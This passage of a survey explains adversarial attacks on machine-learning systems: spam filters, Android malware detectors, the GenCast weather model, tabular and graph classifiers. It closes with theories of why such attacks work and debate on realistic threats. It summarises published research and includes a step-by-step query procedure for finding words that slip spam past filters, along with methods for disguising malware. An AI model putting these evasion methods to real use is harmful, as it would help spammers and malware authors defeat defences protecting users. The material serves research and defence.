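*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces research on adversarial inputs to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Biggio and Roli reject the common belief that this research began around 2014 with deep networks for images. Even before the 2004 paper, another team had misled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of a plastic-like material.

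### Outweighing the suspicious words

The spam filters of that time mostly used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The score of a message x is

$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{w \in x} \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

A word that is more common in spam has a positive weight, and one that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero, and that the threshold is 1. All the figures in this example are invented.

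| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 2% | 0.1% | +3.0 |
| cheap | 3% | 1% | +1.1 |
| order | 4% | 2% | +0.7 |
| agenda | 0.1% | 1% | −2.3 |
| regards | 1% | 3% | −1.1 |
| Thursday | 1% | 2% | −0.7 |

A message with the words "pills", "cheap" and "order" scores 4.8, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda", "regards" and "Thursday" at the bottom, the score falls to 0.7 and the message gets through, even though it is still spam with the same sales pitch.

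Each word shifts the score by the same amount in every message, so a spammer who has found a few words with large negative weights can reuse them in millions of emails. Researchers later found trigger phrases for sentiment classifiers that can be reused in much the same way.

Dalvi and colleagues tested attacks on a spam filter using messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any attack, and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 408. The team then built a filter that also estimates how likely a message is to be a disguised version of a more obvious spam message. This filter missed only 93 of the messages with added words.

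However, this attacker knew every weight in the original filter but did not know that the filter had changed, so the test does not cover a spammer who adapts to the change.

### Finding the words without seeing the weights

A real spammer usually can't see the filter's weights, but can send messages to it. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he demonstrated in 2004 on POPFile, a filter he had written. The first added random words, and only 0.04% of the messages were delivered. The second put a remote image in each message so that the sender could tell whether it had arrived. Another filter then learned which added words had helped. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that worked.

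Graham-Cumming considers this attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list thread about the demonstration, a contributor guessed that words such as "Berkshire" had worked because they were typical of his own mail. The contributor had also seen an easier method in real spam, though very rarely. The spammer replies to something the recipient has posted on a public mailing list and quotes the full text, which probably contains words that the recipient's filter treats as innocent.

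Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, replaced random guessing with a systematic search, for which the spammer only needs an account behind the same filter:

1. Start with a legitimate message and change it word by word into a spam message until the filter blocks it.
2. Keep the last two versions. They differ in one word and get different labels, so both are probably close to the threshold.
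3. Add one dictionary word to the version that the filter just blocks. If the filter now lets it through, the word has a negative weight.
4. Repeat step 3 with other words until the list is long enough.

A longer version of the search also compares the words with one another to find the best ones. The team tested both versions on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters add up word weights, but they learn them by different methods. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

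| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public texts, rare in spam | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Any helpful words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could test messages needed far fewer words to defeat it than to defeat naive Bayes. As with trajectory predictors, the more accurate model was not the more robust. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so much spam already contained them.

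The same researchers proved in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) that an attacker who sees only the decisions of a filter of this type can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changed words. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. In their experiments, the disguises never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. But in 16% of runs on naive Bayes and 28% on maximum entropy, the search could not find a starting pair of messages.

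Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 words per message cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%. After being retrained on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. This test used the same word lists as the retraining, so it does not show how the filters would perform if attackers searched for words again. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of adaptation, the filter began to treat words that spammers overused as suspicious, spammers dropped them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again. Its performance kept alternating between two levels.

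Spam also provides the clearest evidence of evasion outside the laboratory. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text in pictures, which text classifiers could not read. When filters began extracting the text, spammers added noise patterns to the pictures to prevent this. These accounts document real attackers guessing and adapting, but not searching as systematically as in the table.

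### A malicious program must still run

A little computed noise in a recording can mislead speech recognition much as it does image classifiers, but adding noise to a program's file may stop the program from working. Malware authors can change any part of their own program as long as it still does its intended harm.

A learned detector usually does not process the program directly. It first converts it into features, such as a list of ones and zeros that records which permissions the program requests and which functions it calls. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks that only change this list from attacks that change the program itself. Let φ be the conversion, z the program and δ the change to the features that would fool the detector. The attacker has to find an edit T for which

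$$\varphi(T(z)) \approx \varphi(z) + \delta$$

An attacker generally cannot run φ backwards to get a program from a list of features. Suppose the search finds that the detector would pass the program if the program also called a certain map function. The attacker must then insert code to call it, and that code may need a permission and several other functions. Each addition also changes a feature, possibly in a way that makes detection more likely. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

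They set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to automate the edits, the program must keep its harmful behaviour, it must look normal to an analyst, and the changes must survive routine cleaning. One earlier attack only added entries to the file in which an Android app lists its permissions, and a defender can delete permissions that the app never uses. Another may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many of them stopped working. Biggio and Roli add that inserting code that never runs does not affect a detector that observes the program as it runs.

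Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code into malicious apps to disguise them. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version of it hardened against such attacks. They generated thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and concluded that criminals could sell this as a service.

That conclusion is based on how few resources the attack needs, not on observed crimes. Biggio and Roli report that malware has become more varied since the 1990s in response to better defences, and that automatic tools help produce new variants. This shows that malware authors adapt to detection, but not that they compute changes to evade a learned detector.

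### Forecasts of storms that are not coming

The main limitation of an attack on weather forecasting is also that it changes the features without changing the real object. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a learned Google model that predicts global weather in 12-hour steps. Its input is the two most recent states of the atmosphere, each with more than five million values, such as temperature and wind, at 65,160 points on a grid. Falsifying these values doesn't change the real weather, so if the false values produce a forecast of a hurricane, the forecast is wrong.

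The attacker chooses a place, a time and a goal, such as the highest possible wind speed around London in two days. GenCast produces each step of its forecast by starting from random noise and removing it in 40 stages, and computing a gradient through all of them would take too much computing. The attack therefore approximates each step with two stages, one at a high noise level and one at a low one. It runs 50 rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD), with this projection for the perturbation $\delta_v$ of each weather variable v:

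$$\Pi(\delta_v) = (\delta_v - \mu_v)\,\frac{\min(\epsilon, \sigma_v)}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation over the grid, and ε is the largest standard deviation allowed. The formula removes any overall shift and, if $\sigma_v$ exceeds ε, shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack on driving paths.

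The team tested the attack on 100 populous places at random times in 2022. They counted a forecast as extreme if its deviation from normal weather exceeded the 99th percentile.

| Forecast | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Average change at the noise limit of 0.25% | Detected by a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
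| Rain over 12 hours | Below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments this figure is a noise level, and the attack could slightly alter every value on the grid. Noise levels are percentages of the background error, the normal gap between a short-range forecast and the state that meteorologists later reconstruct from observations.

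The wording leaves open whether 0.25% is the size of the perturbation or the amount by which it increases the total noise. The detection results fit the second reading. A perturbation of 0.25% would increase the total by only about three parts in a million, too little for any such test to detect with five million values. Yet the test detected an older attack on temperature 46% of the time, although on average that attack needed less than the limit. Since independent errors add as squares, an increase of 0.25% in the total allows a perturbation of

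$$\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.07$$

or 7% of the normal error. This is still small, but much larger than 0.25% suggests.

The detection rates also apply only to the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast. Larger changes to the forecast, such as 30.7 m/s of extra wind, needed more noise and would be easier to detect. But the test assumed that the defender knows the normal noise level exactly, which no weather service does.

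Hiding a real disaster could be more harmful than inventing one. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three past events. The resulting forecasts no longer showed Cyclone Amphan's rain in the target region or the extreme temperatures of the 2006 European heat wave, and Hurricane Katrina's predicted path no longer reached land near New Orleans. Weather services could check forecasts of extreme events with a conventional physics-based model, but a hidden storm would not prompt such a check. The team does not report whether a conventional model would withstand the same altered data, so the experiments do not show that the weakness comes from machine learning.

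A real attacker would have to falsify measurements before they reach the grid, for example by sabotaging a satellite, tampering with its transmissions or breaking into a ground station. A country that operates weather satellites could also falsify its own data. Weather services combine these measurements with data from many other sources and with their previous forecast. The team estimated how much noise one satellite could add, but did not pass false satellite readings through this process. The attacker would also have to maintain the deception across new forecasts.

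Imgrund and colleagues' attack on AI-based weather forecasting needs the model's parameters, which developers of leading weather models often publish. Without them, an attacker would have to query the system repeatedly, and 1,000 queries would take about 500 days if it makes one forecast every 12 hours. Imgrund and colleagues call their attack the first of its kind, and they carried it out only in simulation.

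### Tables and networks

Banks and insurers often use models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. The applicant supplies some of the entries, but cannot change them independently. For example, an interest-free loan of $12,000 over 12 months must have a monthly payment of $1,000. An attack that lowers the payment to $800 and leaves the rest unchanged produces an impossible application, which a simple check would reject.

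Many studies overlook relations between columns. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers enforced this type of constraint least often, in 28 studies. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of deep learning models on tables, uses an attack that respects these relations. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced the attack, which combines gradient steps with a gradient-free search.

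Researchers disagree on whether such relations also protect the model. Some found that few valid attacks succeeded and concluded that the constraints make models more robust. *CaFA* (2025) reports attacks that obey the constraints, succeed more often than leading earlier attacks and take the attacker less effort, so some of the apparent robustness may have come from weak attacks.

Dalvi and colleagues noted in 2004 that, in practice, fraudsters learn to avoid the actions that gave them away before. They do this by trial and error, without needing access to the detection model or any computed perturbation.

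Some models classify the members of a network, such as web pages connected by links. A graph neural network labels each member using its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker may be able to change a page's label by changing only its links. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented the first study of such attacks on networks whose members have features. Its method, Nettack, changes links and features, either after the model is trained or in its training data.

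Nettack keeps its changes inconspicuous by preserving how many links members typically have and which features tend to occur together. Zügner and colleagues report that the attacks also work on other models and with limited knowledge of the network. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), the method is too slow for large networks, but *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still tests it.

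An attacker's access depends on who can create links. Anyone can link from their own website, and Dalvi and colleagues described in 2004 how website owners were already manipulating pages and links to rise in search results. They targeted ranking formulas rather than graph neural networks, but had the same kind of access that Nettack requires.

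## Why such different systems can be attacked

Spam filters, Go programs and trajectory predictors have little in common with image classifiers, yet attacks work on all of them. A general argument about how developers build and test learned systems explains why this is to be expected:

1. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error small on a set of examples. Developers then test the model on more examples of the same kind.
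2. A small average error still allows large errors on rare inputs, and puts no limit on errors for inputs unlike any of the examples.
3. An attacker doesn't have to pick typical inputs, and can search the allowed set for one that makes the system fail.
4. An attacker with enough freedom should therefore expect to find a failure, unless the developer has done something specific to prevent it.

Suppose a system fails on one typical input in a million. A test on 10,000 random examples has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. This reasoning also applies to systems that don't process images.

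Errors on unfamiliar inputs can be very common. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a deep digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98% of them. They could train a network to reject all such noise, but a single gradient step applied to a noise image still fooled it.

The argument does not show that small changes can cause failures, or that failures are easy to find or useful to an attacker. The nearest failure may require a change that everyone would notice, or a search too long to be practical. The argument also does not show that failures are inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this resistance. Researchers have proposed three main explanations of why small changes so often cause failures, all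 developed for image classifiers.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, the most effective attack raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one. With n input numbers and an average weight of size m, the score changes by

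$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the weights all have size 0.05, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.1. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.9. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. This explains why random noise does much less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size.

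For a linear model, the calculation is exact. One linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of normal images and 99% of images with each pixel changed by 0.25. Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. For comparison, they tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 98% for a deep network. Such units generalise poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

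The linear account also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same direction of change harms them all. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 85% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear account does not explain all the shared mistakes.

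*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the account were strictly true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. But the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the strict version of the account. The score can still rise fairly steadily across many regions, though, which may be why a single gradient step works so often.

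The linear account fits some attacks outside image classification well. Small changes spread over a map image or a global weather grid can add up as it describes. A naive Bayes spam filter is linear, but the spammer adds a few words with large weights instead of making thousands of tiny changes.

Trajectory predictors are more like the spam filter. For the straight-line predictor described earlier, the sideways position three seconds ahead is

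$$p = x_6 + 6\,(x_6 - x_5) = 7x_6 - 6x_5$$

where $x_5$ and $x_6$ are the last two observed positions. If an attacker moves $x_6$ by 0.2 metres to the left and $x_5$ by 0.2 metres to the right, the forecast moves 2.6 metres to the left. The formula εmn gives the same answer, with n = 2 and m = 6.5. The sensitivity comes from the size of the weights, not their number.

Reducing these large weights would make the predictor less sensitive to attacks but also slower to recognise real manoeuvres. It has to respond when a car starts to drift sideways, because the drift may be the start of a lane change, whereas an image classifier can ignore a slight change to every pixel.

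### Errors close to every input

A second, geometric explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, even a small region of errors can be close to most inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the system is wrong on 1% of its surface. The errors are hardest to reach when they form a single round cap, and even then half of all inputs lie within the distance shown in the table.

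| Numbers per input | Example of an input this size | Distance to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A point on a globe | 1.27 |
| 8 | A car's observed path in nuScenes | 0.82 |
| 784 | A small image of a digit | 0.083 |
| 150,528 | A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 0.006 |

An attacker may have to move an input made of three numbers by more than the sphere's radius, but can move one made of 150,528 numbers by less than 1% of the radius and still succeed. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, in which trained networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the error rate was below one in 100 million. But real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had shown the same tight limit for image datasets.

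Trajectory predictors are a good test of this explanation because their inputs are small. On nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues altered a history of only eight numbers (four positions with two coordinates each), which raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 48% to 153%, depending on the predictor. Longer histories did not make the attack stronger. For all three predictors, ADE rose by a larger percentage on Apolloscape, where the history has 12 numbers, than on NGSIM, where it has 30. The datasets also differ in their limits on acceleration and in how far ahead the models predict, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension.

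An attack therefore doesn't need high-dimensional input to work. Attacks on trajectory predictors succeed even though the input contains few numbers, partly because each change is large. A city car at 10 metres per second covers five metres between consecutive nuScenes positions, so a one-metre shift is a fifth of that distance.

### Useful cues that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the right label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Let f(x) measure how strongly an input shows some pattern, scaled so that its average is zero, and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The pattern is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change:

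$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{d \in S}\, y\,f(x+d)\Big] > 0$$

An invented example with two measurements shows why a classifier would depend on a fragile pattern. Measurement A averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. A classifier using only A is correct 84% of the time, and one using only B is correct 98% of the time. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score A + 40B.

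A typical member of the first class scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who can lower each measurement by 0.2 changes A to 0.8 and B to −0.1, and the score becomes 0.8 − 4 = −3.2. The label flips, although A has barely changed. A person who looks only at A would see no reason for the mistake. Removing B from the classifier would protect it from this attack but reduce its accuracy from 99% to 84%.

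To test whether real classifiers depend on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier output "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier only on images like this, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

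In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, consistent wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

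CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A classifier that learned only the visible content of the consistently mislabelled images should do even worse, but the classifier trained on them was right 43.7% of the time. The small perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of normal images.

The team also built a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained classifier. A model trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy under attack. The images had as many pixels as before, so input dimension alone cannot explain why the original classifier was vulnerable.

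According to Ilyas and colleagues, attacks transfer because different models learn the same fragile patterns. They trained five types of network on images altered to fool a sixth model. Attacks on the sixth model transferred most often to the types that learned the most from these images.

Other researchers disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in the same sense as normal image content. It argues that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

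Trajectory predictors provide only weak support for this account. Zhang and colleagues believe their crafted paths transfer because different predictors share internal patterns. But the obvious shared pattern is the car's recent movement, which is neither hidden nor meaningless, since human drivers use it too. Transfer to Trajectron++ was also weak. A stronger test, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, would copy the image experiment by training a new predictor on crafted paths paired with the false forecasts they cause, then testing it on normal driving.

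The planning tasks that Obadinma and Zhu renamed fit better, since familiar names are useful hints that an attacker can remove, and the same new names made several models perform worse. Unlike the image patterns, these names are visible to people, who probably use them as hints too. The hints are fragile only because the attacker is allowed to replace every name. They could be robust if the attacker could only add typing errors, so whether a pattern is fragile depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

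### Where the general argument needs correcting

The general argument is not enough to predict which models will be most vulnerable. On two datasets, the simple predictor FQA did better under attack than Trajectron++, which uses more information. Extra information can therefore make a model both more accurate on normal driving and easier to mislead.

A developer can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks by design. Symbolic solvers, for example, ignore what names mean, so attacks that rely on misleading names don't work on them. This design doesn't protect them against other changes.

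A system can also be vulnerable without being learned. Neither the planner that stopped between two boxes nor the two that Sadeghi and colleagues attacked had learned its decisions from data. Tuning those two on typical perception errors left the same gap between typical and worst cases as training does. The argument's opening premise should therefore cover any system whose developers judge it by its performance on typical cases.

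Gilmer and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. A spam score is a good sign of spam until spammers write their messages to lower it. They still see a reason to study learned systems in particular, because these can fail in ways that people and ordinary software have not, and tests on normal data may not reveal those failures.

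The Go attacks fit the general argument better than they fit any of the three explanations for images. KataGo's training games probably contained few such rings of stones, and the attacks involved neither a small perturbation nor a pattern invisible to people.

### Whether anyone would attack this way

Gilmer and colleagues argue that many attacks in the research literature do not match anything a real attacker would do. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing case.

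In researchers' best-known example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works more reliably. Similarly, someone who wants to get past a face recognition system and a human guard would prefer a disguise that fools both.

The same objection applies to crafted driving paths. Anyone can make an automated vehicle brake by pulling out in front of it, without having to compute a path and follow it to within centimetres. An attacker doesn't need a subtle attack but might still prefer one because, as Gilmer and colleagues mention, it can be easier to deny and may remain usable for longer.

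They also point out that an attacker can submit normal inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that increase the error rate on normal inputs, as some for trajectory predictors would, make this easier. Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how much the overall number of errors matters. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the single-step attack produces one altered version of each image, a tiny fraction of all possible images, but that version is usually misclassified.

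Goodfellow would choose between accuracy on normal inputs and robustness to attacks by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended image classifier was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of the inputs came from attackers using the assumed method.

Searching for the worst case can be useful even if there is no attacker, because it can reveal failures that might happen by accident. Sadeghi and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. They found that the crashes could reveal weaknesses in the planning system that random tests had missed, and they recommend that developers include worst-case searches in their testing. Developers can use such a search to find a rare failure without waiting for it to turn up in random tests, and estimate its probability later.

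Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as a way to find realistic worst cases. The frequent changes in acceleration in their crafted paths also occur in a small share of normal driving. Even without an attack, average displacement error was 31% higher in scenes where the car's average acceleration exceeded 1 m/s² than in calmer scenes. Language-model planners may also encounter unhelpful names by accident, for example in poorly documented software, and random words alone made some of their plans fail.

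This is a good reason to search among inputs that could really occur, but a weaker one to search among paths no car could drive or names nobody would choose. Even for realistic inputs, finding a failure does not show how often it will happen.

### One phenomenon or several

The term "adversarial vulnerability" covers failures that are found by the same kind of test but have different causes. In each test, someone searches a set of allowed inputs for one that makes the system fail, and good average performance does not rule out such an input. Thousands of tiny changes to a map image can mislead a trajectory predictor, as can changes to a few influential positions in a driving path. Unfamiliar names in a task can mislead a planning model. An Apollo vehicle stops between two boxes because its safety margin is too large.

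The causes vary even among image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile patterns in the data are not the only source of adversarial examples, and mention attacks that another researcher built without using such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained model.

Failed defences also suggest that there is no single weakness to repair. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel, which was then the best defence for digit images. The model got every image wrong when the attacker could change only the background, but by any amount. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. People could still read the digits in both tests. Similarly, training KataGo against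 one kind of ring did not protect it from the next kind.

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy does not settle the question either. It separates evasion from poisoning, which helps a developer decide which stage of a system to protect, but two evasion attacks can have entirely different causes. Retraining may help a classifier that relies on fragile patterns, whereas a planner with too large a safety margin needs a different rule.
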